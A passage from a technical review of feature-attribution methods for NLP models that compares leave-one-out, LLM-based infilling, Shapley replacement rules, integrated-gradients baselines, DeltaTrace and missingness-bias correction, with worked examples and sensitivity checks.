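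They therefore tried tests they considered less biased. In one, they removed the highest-scoring words from all the film reviews and trained new classifiers on what was left. If a method finds the words that matter, the new classifiers should do worse. Removing 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out, 76.2% with input marginalization, and 89.2% with randomly chosen words. This was the only one of six comparisons in which the difference between the two methods was statistically significant, so it is weak evidence for leave-one-out.

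The other results also favoured deletion. When the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer, 71% of the leave-one-out scores for film reviews changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalization. Leave-one-out also agreed better with the words people had marked as important. Its agreement score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.534 against input marginalization's 0.519 for film reviews, and 0.232 against 0.093 for the longer passages. Agreement with people measures plausibility more than faithfulness, but a method that gives low scores to predictable words is likely to miss many of the words people mark.

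Deletion may have done well because removing one word rarely confuses a classifier. Removing one word reduced accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points on the three datasets. LIME removes about half the words at once, which reduced accuracy by 16 to 26 points, so natural replacements can help more there. Pham and colleagues used BERT to replace the words LIME removes with the words BERT rated most likely. In the retraining test with 30% of the words deleted, accuracy fell to 70.8% with this version and to 77.5% with ordinary LIME. The BERT version did better at every deletion level tested, though it agreed slightly less with human markings.

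This suggests that deletion is a good default for scoring single words, and that a language model becomes more useful as the gaps get larger. Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization might work better for phrases. Hiding all of "hot air balloons" would at least remove the clues that let BERT restore each word.

### LIME-LLM

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more controlled kind of replacement. It follows LIME but has a large language model fill the gaps. Each mask lists the words to keep and the words to replace, and produces exactly one new text. The model must copy the kept words unchanged. This rule responds to LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase the text freely. If a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, grammar and tone together, nobody can tell which change affected the classifier.

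For each explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 texts in a single call. Ten use neutral infilling, where the replacements are meant to preserve the predicted label, and ten use boundary infilling, where they are meant to change it. For boundary texts, the software tends to mask words that are likely to matter, and the prompt forbids replacing them with synonyms, so "terrible" may become "great" but not "poor". The classifier then labels all 20 texts, and the software fits LIME's linear formula to the results, measuring each text's similarity to the original by both meaning and wording.

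Mihaila and colleagues compared LIME-LLM with four methods on 150 short texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. They measured how often a word that people had marked as important scored higher than an unmarked word. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
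| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three datasets, but its 135% improvement over LIME on ungrammatical sentences is less impressive than it sounds, because LIME-LLM's 0.598 is not far above chance and LIME's 0.255 is far below it. Mihaila and colleagues say LIME scored low because broken sentences provide no signal. But a lack of signal should give scores near 0.5, so something systematic must have pushed LIME's ranking towards the wrong words.

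With only 50 texts per dataset, the lead over integrated gradients on film reviews could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which focuses more on whether the highest-scoring words are correct, integrated gradients did better on film reviews (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly better on hateful posts. LIME-LLM's result on hateful posts also fell from 0.627 to 0.550, below that of integrated gradients, when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude as the language model.

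LIME-LLM addresses part of the objection in *Double Trouble*. The ban on synonyms stops the language model from restoring an important word's meaning in the boundary texts, but neutral infilling is designed to keep the label. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative because of the word "terrible". A neutral text that replaces "terrible" with "poor" leaves the probability at 0.95, and a boundary text that replaces it with "great" lowers the probability to 0.05. Neutral texts alone would give the word a score of 0, boundary texts alone 0.90, and an equal mixture 0.45. The score therefore depends partly on the decision to write ten texts of each kind.

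The ban also helps little when the context allows only one word. If "air balloons" stays in the text, "hot" has almost no natural alternative. A mask that hides the whole phrase avoids the problem, but then the linear formula needs other masks to separate the three words, and only 20 texts are available.

The boundary texts also introduce the risk of missing words that matter to the classifier but not to a human reader. The software hides the words it predicts will matter and prompts a language model for replacements that change the label. This works well when the classifier and a human reader rely on the same words. It could work badly for the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", because a language model prompted to turn an atheist's post into a Christian's might never change that word. The experiment measured quality only by agreement with human markings, which would not reveal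 such a failure. Retraining or randomising the classifier, as Pham and colleagues did, would better test whether LIME-LLM overcomes their objection.

LIME-LLM is at least practical for short texts. It produced the 150 explanations with 150 calls in just under an hour, while LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours. LLiMe also failed on 86% of the hateful posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

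### Replacements that have to agree

A language model chooses replacements to fit the remaining text, whereas Captum draws them from a list without looking at it. The difference matters most for words that have to agree, like "Dave" and "His". Suppose the only possible pairs are "Dave" with "His" and "Sarah" with "Her", each equally common. There are three ways to draw replacements:

| Rule | Only "His" replaced | Both words replaced |
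|---|---|---|
| fit the kept text | always "His" | a matching pair |
| ignore the kept text, but draw the replacements together | "His" or "Her" | a matching pair |
| draw each replacement separately | "His" or "Her" | possibly "Sarah" with "His" |

In an invented example, a model ignores the name, and the target is 1 for "His" and 0 for "Her". The target averages 0.5 under all three rules when both words are replaced. If the replacements don't depend on the kept text, the average is also 0.5 when only "Dave" is kept, and it is 1 when only "His" is kept. The Shapley values are then 0 for the name and 0.5 for the pronoun, which matches how the model works.

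If the replacements fit the kept text, keeping only "Dave" gives an output of 1, because the pronoun has to be "His". Each word now has a Shapley value of 0.25, so the name gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Both leave-one-out scores are zero, because either word alone is enough to keep the output at 1. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" were near zero for the same reason.

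Kumar et al. (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Replacements that ignore the kept text create mismatched inputs such as "Dave … Her", to which the model may respond erratically. Someone could also build a model that discriminates on ordinary inputs but behaves fairly on mismatched ones, so that the explanation hides the discrimination. Replacements that fit the kept text avoid these inputs, but they require a model of how the words depend on each other, and they give credit to words that have no effect of their own.

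That credit can be useful. If a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, an auditor may want race to get a score even though the model never receives it directly. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) still rejects fitted replacements for correlated features, because they make correlation look like causation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. That position is more convincing, provided that readers are told which question the explanation answers. People may find replacements that ignore the kept text easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version that draws every feature separately as the clearest.

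Drawing replacements in matching pairs can still produce mismatches. The code that Miglani and colleagues published for the table about Dave pairs each name with a pronoun but scores the two separately, so a Shapley calculation can keep "Dave" and replace "His" with "Her". The code also draws the city and state separately, which allows "Seattle, MA". Captum's later tutorial pairs the name with the pronoun and the city with the state, and treats each pair as a single unit. In the invented example, such a unit scores 0.5 under any rule that draws matching pairs.

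For free text, Kim and colleagues extend their method to two hidden words by choosing one replacement and then choosing the other to fit it:

$$p(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j \mid x_{\setminus i,j}) = p(\tilde{x}_j \mid x_{\setminus i,j})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i}, \tilde{x}_j)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i,j}$ is the text without either word, and the last factor uses the text with $\tilde{x}_j$ already in place. This makes "Sarah" and "Her" likely to appear together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Filling gaps one at a time may make little difference in practice. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill LIME's gaps and got similar results whether they filled them all at once or one at a time.

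An analyst who needs separate scores for the name and the pronoun can look for replacements that also fit with the original words. "Alex" goes with both "His" and "Her", and "Their" can follow "Dave" or "Alex". Every combination of original and replacement words is then an ordinary English prompt, and the scores compare a gendered word with a neutral one.

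## Choosing a baseline for gradient-based methods

Every prompt that combines "Dave" or "Alex" with "His" or "Their" is ordinary English. Integrated gradients can use the same words as its baseline, but it also runs the model on intermediate inputs between the original words and their replacements, and these inputs don't correspond to any words. The baseline therefore determines both which comparison the scores measure and which of these unfamiliar inputs the model processes.

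### From gradients to a score for each token

Let $X_{ik}$ be the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $i$, and $B_{ik}$ the matching number in the baseline. Integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the text along a straight line:

$$P(\alpha) = B + \alpha(X - B)$$

The input is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the text at $\alpha = 1$. Each number changes at the constant rate $X_{ik} - B_{ik}$ along the way. By the chain rule, which *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) uses in the same derivation, the target changes at the rate

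$$\frac{d f(P(\alpha))}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \sum_k (X_{ik} - B_{ik})\, \frac{\partial f(P(\alpha))}{\partial P_{ik}}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $f(X) - f(B)$. The terms on the right that belong to token $i$ are its score:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k (X_{ik} - B_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(P(\alpha))}{\partial P_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows directly from this derivation and holds for any baseline.

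The sum over $k$ has to keep the signs. If the three numbers in a token's embedding contributed +0.5, −0.3 and +0.1, the token's score would be 0.3, while adding absolute values would give 0.9. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process text and images together, keeps the signs in this sum, then takes the absolute value of each token's score and reports it as a share of the total. These shares show how strongly each token counted, but not whether it raised or lowered the target.

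Software can't calculate the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient over a limited number of points. Take $f(x) = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1, where the score should be 1. If the software divides the line into $m$ equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each, it gets $1 + 1/m$, which is 2 with one step, 1.125 with eight and 1.02 with fifty. The error appears as a gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output from baseline to input, which should be equal under completeness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article about image classifiers, suggests comparing this gap with the size of the output and adding steps if the gap is too large.

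Closing the gap doesn't necessarily make the scores more useful. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, explained a BERT sentiment classifier with 50 and then 250 steps. The gap shrank from 0.304 to 0.055, but masking the top-scoring fifth of the words lowered the prediction by almost the same amount, 0.345 with 50 steps and 0.352 with 250. The check also can't separate good baselines from bad ones, because any baseline passes with enough steps.

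The factor $X_{ik} - B_{ik}$ also means that a feature equal to its baseline always gets a score of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0. With a baseline of 0, the method attributes none of the patient's risk to this reading, although a level that low would be fatal.

For text, this is useful when the prompt contains formatting that doesn't need a score. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* keeps the template and special tokens in the baseline and replaces only the user's text, using padding tokens, or end-of-sequence tokens if the model has no padding token. The formatting then scores zero. But if the replacement is the end-of-sequence token and the user's text already contains one to separate two documents, that token also scores zero, even if it strongly affects the output.

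### The hidden baseline in gradient times input

A cheaper method, gradient times input, uses only the gradient at the text itself:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k X_{ik}\, \frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_{ik}}$$

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out that this formula is integrated gradients with a single step and an implicit baseline of all zeros. For $f(x) = x^2$, the formula gives the score of 2 from the one-step calculation above.

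Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give identical scores if the gradient is constant all the way from zero to the text, as it is when the target is a linear function of the embeddings. They can also rank the tokens the same way but give them scores of different sizes. In the fraud filter $f = x_1x_2x_3$, gradient times input gives each token a score of 1 and integrated gradients gives each 1/3.

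For language models, the extra steps in integrated gradients may bring no benefit over gradient times input. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on six models and two datasets, using 20 points and a null baseline for integrated gradients. In their test of removing the highest-scoring tokens, integrated gradients did clearly worse in 6 of the 12 cases, about equally well in 5 and better in 1. With Gemma-3 1B on narrative passages, its summary score was 0.69, compared with 1.56 for gradient times input. But it beat every other method in the study on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

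One possible reason for the poor results is that many current models divide each position's vector by its size at the start of every layer. Halving the embedding of "good" barely changes the result of that division, so the first layer's attention processes the halved embedding much like the original. The attention's behaviour changes mostly in a short stretch very close to zero, which 20 evenly spaced points could easily miss.

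### Why the points in between are not text

The midpoint between the embeddings of "good" and "bad" is not the embedding of "mediocre" or any other word, except by coincidence. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens provides only 100,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a straight line between two of them will almost never pass through a third. During ordinary training, the model receives only these embeddings, so its gradient at a point between them describes how it responds to an input that training never covered.

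The other words in the sentence change at the same time. Halfway from "not good" to two [MASK] tokens, each embedding is the average of a word's embedding and the [MASK] embedding, and no English phrase corresponds to that pair.

These points may influence the scores more than the text does. In the image classifier that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines, the output rose quickly near the baseline and then flattened, so the largest gradients came from the images closest to blank. If a language model behaves the same way, the scores depend most on the inputs that least resemble text.

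### Moving the path closer to real words

Discretized integrated gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, replaces the straight line with a chain of points near real words. It starts at the word it has to score and repeatedly moves to a nearby word in the vocabulary. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, objected that this chain can wander far from both the word and the baseline, with uneven gaps between its points. Their version stays closer to the line:

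1. Place equally spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the word.
2. Find the vocabulary words nearest to each point.
3. Choose one of these words as an anchor and adjust its embedding so that every number lies between its value at the baseline and its value at the word.
4. Multiply the gradient at each adjusted anchor by the distance to the next one, dimension by dimension, and add up the results.

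For example, suppose the word's embedding is $(4, 1)$, the baseline is $(0, 3)$ and a nearby word has the embedding $(3, 0.5)$. The 3 lies between 0 and 4, but the 0.5 doesn't lie between 1 and 3, so step 3 changes the anchor to $(3, 1)$. Both discretized methods can choose as the anchor either the word that needs the smallest adjustment or the word with the most numbers already in range.

After the adjustment, the anchor is no longer a word. It has hundreds of dimensions, and many of its numbers are likely to need changing, so the path passes near real words but rarely through them. Sinha Roy and Kundu make the adjustment because they consider it necessary for approximating the integral by a sum. Enguehard tested this requirement and found it unnecessary.

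The points are also far apart, which makes the sum inaccurate. Across four datasets, the median gap in completeness was 30% to 110% for the original discretized method and 15% to 31% for the uniform version. Sundararajan and colleagues usually got within 5% with a straight-line path. To reduce the gap, Sinha Roy and Kundu insert the average of each pair of neighbouring points, so some points on the path again fall between words.

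They report that their version did better than the other two methods in nearly all tests. But it also replaced the padding baseline of the original discretized method with [MASK], so the path may not explain all of the improvement. Enguehard used [MASK] as the baseline for both plain and discretized integrated gradients, with three models and three datasets. In all nine combinations, masking the words the plain method ranked highest lowered the log probability of the prediction more than masking those the discretized method ranked highest. At least for these classifiers, the choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than keeping the path close to real words.

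### Changing one word at a time

Enguehard considers the simultaneous change of all words a more serious problem than the lack of words along the path. Sequential integrated gradients therefore works as follows:

1. Replace one word with [MASK] and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.
2. Move that word's embedding along a straight line from [MASK] back to the original, and average the gradients.
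3. Add up the contributions of the numbers in the embedding.
4. Repeat for every other word, then divide all the scores by their overall size.

Because only one word moves at a time, completeness holds separately for each word. Before step 4, the score is

$$\phi_i = f(X) - f(X \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

This is the leave-one-out score with [MASK] as the placeholder. The path affects only how the score is divided among the numbers in the embedding, and step 3 discards that division. Sequential integrated gradients, if calculated exactly, therefore gives the same scores as leave-one-out, but more slowly. With 50 steps per word, a 25-word sentence needs 1,250 gradient calculations, while leave-one-out needs 26 ordinary runs of the model. Enguehard took about five days on one graphics processor to explain BERT's predictions for 2,000 long film reviews.

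The good results of sequential integrated gradients are therefore evidence for leave-one-out with [MASK]. Across three models, three sets of film reviews and three measures, the method beat plain integrated gradients in 23 of 27 comparisons, though all the measures involve hiding words from the model, much as the method itself does. It performed about equally well with padding and [MASK], whereas plain integrated gradients did much better with [MASK]. A plausible reason is that one padding token in an otherwise normal sentence affects the model less than a whole sentence of padding. Like leave-one-out, sequential integrated gradients can give interchangeable words such as "superb" and "wonderful" scores of zero when both appear in a review.

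### Measuring whether a baseline is neutral

Enguehard recommends [MASK] over padding, arguing that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu make the same recommendation for a conflicting reason, suggesting that training may have changed the padding embedding so that it is no longer neutral. Either could be true of a particular model, so it is better to measure neutrality than to infer it from the training history.

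Sinha Roy and Kundu did measure it, by recording a model's output for inputs of different lengths made up entirely of one token:

| Input made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Some of the values are above 1, so they are not probabilities, and 0.05 doesn't mean 5%. If the output for a 25-token text were 3.00, the scores would add up to 2.95 with [MASK] and 2.20 with padding. A single [MASK] is hardly more neutral than a single padding token, and padding gets less neutral again between 50 and 100 tokens. An analyst who repeats this test should therefore use baselines of the same length as the texts to be explained.

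An output near zero doesn't show that the model treats the input as empty. BERT's original training hid only about 15% of the tokens, so a row of 25 [MASK] tokens is unusual input even for BERT. The low output could be partly coincidence. For models without [MASK], such as GPT, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros, but their table shows that padding can be far from neutral.

### Looking for the most uncertain input

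Instead of testing a few candidates, an analyst can search for a neutral input. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defined the baseline as the input that makes a classifier's prediction as uncertain as possible:

$$B = \arg\max_x \Big(-\sum_c p_c(x) \log p_c(x)\Big)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$, and the expression in brackets is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The software starts from some input and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that increases the entropy. It only has to do this once per model, because the result doesn't depend on the input to be explained.

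Tan also found a reason why zeros sometimes work well as baselines. In some of the networks tested, entropy peaked close to zero. In two others, both the peak and the baselines that gave the best explanations were away from zero.

All the tests used small tables or images. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the new baseline scored 0.321 and zeros scored 0.272, where higher is better. On a larger network for colour photographs, the new baseline scored 0.445, slightly below the 0.451 for random noise. The measure probably favoured the new baseline, because it tracked entropy and replaced pixels with the maximum-entropy input.

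This approach assumes that an uncertain prediction means an uninformative input, which is doubtful for text. A sentiment classifier might give "great acting, terrible plot" a 50% chance of being positive, although both halves express clear sentiment. A two-class classifier is usually this uncertain about a vast number of inputs, and the definition doesn't favour those with no evidence for either class over those with equal evidence for both. Adjusting embeddings freely also tends to produce vectors that match no token.

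### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients avoids relying on one baseline by averaging over many:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{B \sim \mathcal{D},\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[\sum_k (X_{ik} - B_{ik})\, \frac{\partial f(B + \alpha(X - B))}{\partial P_{ik}}\right]$$

For each sample, the software draws a baseline $B$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, often the training data, and picks a random point on the line from $B$ to the text $X$. The scores add up to $f(X)$ minus the model's average output on the baselines. A feature that matches one baseline differs from most of the others, so it no longer automatically scores zero. However, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that the calculation needs more samples to reach the same accuracy.

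Averaging over a collection of baselines assumes that the collection represents what the input could have been instead. *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews this work, describes averaging as a way to reduce dependence on any single baseline. But someone still has to choose the collection. Comparing a complaint with other complaints explains what is unusual about it, while comparing it with all customer messages also explains why the model treats it as a complaint.

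Unlike images of equal size, reviews differ in length, and the fifth token of one has no particular relation to the fifth token of another. The method would therefore compare "good" with whatever token is in the same position, perhaps a comma or half of a surname. Templates avoid this problem because each field has a natural counterpart, so averaging is easiest to justify for prompts like the one about Dave.

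### Training a model on its own baseline

If no suitable baseline exists, developers can build one into the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Steerling was trained to fill in masked tokens, with the masking rate chosen at random for each block of text. It therefore learned from text with a few gaps and from text that was mostly gaps, so a heavily masked prompt is much less unusual for it than for BERT.

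Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients with the [MASK] embedding as the baseline. They argue that [MASK] is a learned representation of "no information at this position", while zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs for an autoregressive model. This is a strong argument for the choice of baseline. But they go too far when they say that the path from the baseline to the input also runs through states the model was trained on, because the path mixes [MASK] with real tokens, and each position in training held only one or the other.

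Madsen and colleagues argue for [MASK] as the baseline, but they report no comparison with zeros or padding in their account of input attribution. Their four interpretability metrics all concern a different component, which links outputs to human-readable concepts. A simple test would be to replace the baseline and generate the explanations again.

Leave-one-out with [MASK] might make better use of this training than integrating along a path. Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the change in the output when an absence baseline replaces that token. Leave-one-out measures exactly this, using only the kinds of input that Steerling was trained on. Madsen and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients specifies the path of one token but not what happens to the others. If the others stay fixed, the exact integrated-gradients score equals the leave-one-out score. If all the tokens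 move together, the scores divide up the difference in output between the full prompt and a completely masked one, and can differ from the attribution as defined.

Using [MASK] as the baseline also leads the model to predict the missing word from context, so a predictable word such as "hot" before "air balloons" can get a low score even if the model relies on it.

### Two runs instead of a path

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids intermediate points without any special training. It replaces all the tokens to be scored with end-of-sequence tokens and keeps the rest of the prompt and the response fixed. It runs the model once on the original text and once on the altered version, then divides the difference in the response's log probability among the replaced tokens.

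Ordinary gradients use the slope at a single point, whereas DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two runs. If an operation inside the model takes an input from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and its output from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the slope is

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

For $x^2$ between 0 and 1, this slope is 1, so the score is exactly 1 without any intermediate steps. DeltaTrace splits the effect of a joint change equally between two changing numbers when they are multiplied. It passes the slopes backwards through every operation to the embeddings, and the scores add up to the measured difference.

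The drawback is that the scores depend on the order of the model's calculations. Suppose the fraud filter multiplies "gift" by "card" and then the result by "codes", with each number going from 0 to 1. At the last multiplication, half the credit goes to "codes" and half to the product of "gift" and "card", which is split so that they get 1/4 each. If the filter multiplied "card" by "codes" first, "gift" would get 1/2. The filter's outputs would be the same in either order, and integrated gradients would give every token 1/3. Few readers of the scores would expect the order to matter, though it is arguably part of how the model works.

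DeltaTrace's scores still depend on how the model treats the end-of-sequence token. If a passage of these tokens makes the response improbable because they signal document boundaries or act as attention sinks, the scores reflect both that effect and the effect of the missing information. Liang and colleagues also use end-of-sequence tokens in their deletion test, where DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, so this test can't show whether another replacement would be better. Their evidence-recovery test doesn't have this problem. When the model had to follow chains of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 88% of the relevant tokens, compared with 77% for the earlier method FlashTrace. They compared seven methods but did not include integrated gradients.

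### Zeros in a study of evaluation awareness

Zero vectors remain a common baseline, and a September 2026 study shows how they can affect a conclusion. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) examined how small language models recognise that a prompt comes from a test. They asked two Phi-3 models to label 300 texts "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They then applied integrated gradients to the difference between the two labels' logits, using a zero baseline and 50 steps.

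The top 5% of tokens received about 70% of the attribution in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model relies on a few formatting cues, such as the markers of multiple-choice answers, while the larger one uses more of the context.

With a baseline of zeros, $X_{ik} - B_{ik}$ is $X_{ik}$, so a token with a large embedding tends to get a large score. The two models have different embeddings, which could explain some of the difference between 70% and 45%. Singh and Chaudhary give no reason for choosing zeros. But a separate experiment also supports their conclusion. Another language model sorted the models' written explanations, and it classed 90% of the smaller model's and 60% of the larger model's as being about formatting or artificial-looking details.

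The zeros also replaced the instructions to choose between the two labels. Near the start of the path, the input therefore contained no readable instructions, but the gradients there still counted towards the scores. Singh and Chaudhary then set the instructions' own scores to zero so that only the text received credit, which meant the remaining scores no longer had to add up to the change in the target. Keeping the instructions unchanged in the baseline would solve both problems. The scores would then explain how the text changed the model's answer, starting from a prompt that still included the instructions.

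## Measuring how much the scores depend on the baseline

The study of evaluation awareness used only a baseline of zeros. Repeating the calculation with one or two other baselines would show how much the results depend on that choice. The same check is worth running whenever another analyst could reasonably have chosen a different baseline.

### Comparing several baselines

Disagreement between baselines counts against a conclusion only if the baselines are used to answer the same question. Deletion and "very bad" gave different scores for "not good" because they make different comparisons, so neither result casts doubt on the other. Sarpong and Commey go further and consider baseline dependence a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present scores that depend on it as canonical. This seems too lenient when several baselines suit the question equally well. For example,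 someone comparing "lawyer" with other occupations has no reason to prefer one sensible list of occupations to another. If the conclusion changes with the list, it is unreliable even when the list is stated.

A sensitivity check has five steps:

1. Choose three to five baselines that suit the question about equally well.
2. Keep the units, the target, the method and its settings the same. For a generative model, also keep the response the same.
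3. Compute the scores with every baseline for a sample of texts, because agreement on a single text may be luck.
4. For each pair of baselines, compare the rankings, the top units and the signs.
5. If the calculation involves chance, repeat it with the same baseline and new random seeds to see how much the scores vary anyway.

The list in step 1 should leave out baselines with a known defect, because they would make the scores look less stable than they are. Madsen and colleagues would exclude zeros and padding for autoregressive models. Step 2 matters because the scores also depend on which question is asked about the model's output. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, the same method produced different scores when that question changed.

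The check takes little compute for leave-one-out. Scoring 20 sentences with four baselines requires 81 runs of the model, because all four baselines share the run on the full text.

Rankings and signs need separate comparisons because one can change without the other. Suppose one placeholder lowers the target by 2 more than another, whichever unit it replaces. Switching to the first placeholder then raises every leave-one-out score by 2. The ranking stays the same, but a unit that scored −1 now scores +1. The rank correlation would be 1, so reporting it alone would hide the sign change.

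### Separating the baseline from sampling noise

Some baselines vary from run to run. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, call a baseline stochastic if running the same procedure twice can produce different values, and dynamic if it depends on the input. A replacement sampled from BERT's suggestions is both, while a [MASK] token is neither. Shapley values also vary between runs if the software samples the orders in which it adds units. Using the same sampled orders for every baseline removes some of this noise from the comparison.

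Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline has no sampling noise, but using too few steps can still distort the scores. Sarpong and Commey suggest comparing each result with one computed with more steps before concluding that two explanations really disagree.

Selecting the worst case also exaggerates instability. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) searched for up to four synonym replacements that changed a method's ranking of tokens as much as possible while barely changing the classifier's output. For BERT on film reviews, the Spearman correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.73 for integrated gradients and 0.60 for leave-one-out. Randomly assigned scores got −0.34, although two unrelated rankings have an average correlation of 0, because the search had selected unusually large disagreements. An analyst who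 compares five baselines has ten pairs to choose from, so reporting all ten correlations, or their median and range, is better than reporting only the lowest.

Yin and colleagues used zeros as the baseline throughout, so their correlations measure sensitivity to wording, not to the baseline. The results do suggest that noise can have a large effect. On longer reviews from Yelp, LIME's correlation was 0.002, compared with 0.79 for integrated gradients. LIME draws random subsets of words, which probably explains part of its low correlation.

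### An example with five units

In this invented example, an analyst scores units A to E with two baselines:

| Unit | Score, baseline 1 | Rank | Score, baseline 2 | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

With no ties, the Spearman correlation of $n$ units depends only on the differences in rank, $d_i$:

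$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{5 \times 24} = 0.1$$

The top two units are A and B with the first baseline, and B and D with the second, so the two lists share one unit. The scores for D and E change sign.

This is about as much agreement as chance would produce. Of the 120 possible ways to rank five units, 57 have a correlation of at least 0.1 with any given ranking. Two pairs drawn at random from five units share at least one unit 70% of the time. With so few units, even a much higher correlation on one text would be weak evidence, which is another reason to repeat the comparison on many texts.

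The scores add up to 10 with the first baseline and 9 with the second, and both sets could satisfy completeness exactly, so you can't detect the problem from the totals.

Suppose each score is an average of ten runs, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 for D and 4 for E with either baseline. The standard error of the difference between two averages is the standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/10}$, which is 0.22 for D and 1.8 for E. D's change of 4 is therefore far too large to be noise. E's change of 3 is only 1.7 standard errors, so the analyst can't yet say that the baseline caused it. Forty runs per baseline would halve the standard error and probably show whether it did.

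The analyst can still report that B raised the target with both baselines and was among the top two each time. A also raised it both times, but its rank depends on the baseline. C scored 1 with both, though that score needs the same check against noise before anyone relies on it. D lowered the target relative to the first baseline and raised it relative to the second, so an accurate report includes both comparisons.

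The two columns shouldn't be averaged, because D would then get a score of 1, which suggests a weak positive effect that neither baseline produced. The analyst also can't name a single most important unit, or say that D or E supports the output, without naming the baseline.

### Missingness bias

Different baselines can give similar scores and still share a defect. If every placeholder pushes a classifier towards the same class, the scores will look stable but be wrong in the same way. One test for this is to compare the classifier's predictions on ordinary texts with its predictions on texts that have units missing.

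Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure from earlier work on images. Let $p_c$ be the share of unaltered inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after each feature has been removed at random with some fixed probability. Missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

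$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is zero if the classifier calls the same share of complete messages and messages with missing words urgent. If it calls 50% of complete messages urgent but 80% of messages with missing words, the bias is $0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4 = 0.19$.

The value can be zero even when removing words causes many errors, because opposite errors cancel. If removal changes the prediction from urgent to routine for 30% of the messages and from routine to urgent for another 30%, the share of each label stays the same. The value can also be high for reasons other than the placeholder. Removing half the words from urgent messages may remove the ones that made them urgent, and a good classifier should then call fewer of them urgent.

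### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, published in March 2026. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear formula to its logits $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

For a question with four possible answers, $W$ is a table of 16 numbers and $b$ has four. The software fits these 20 numbers on pairs of complete and altered texts, so that the corrected output for the altered text matches the class the model predicted for the complete one as closely as possible. This takes a few seconds. Because the distortion grows as more words are removed, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each removal rate (10%, 20% and so on).

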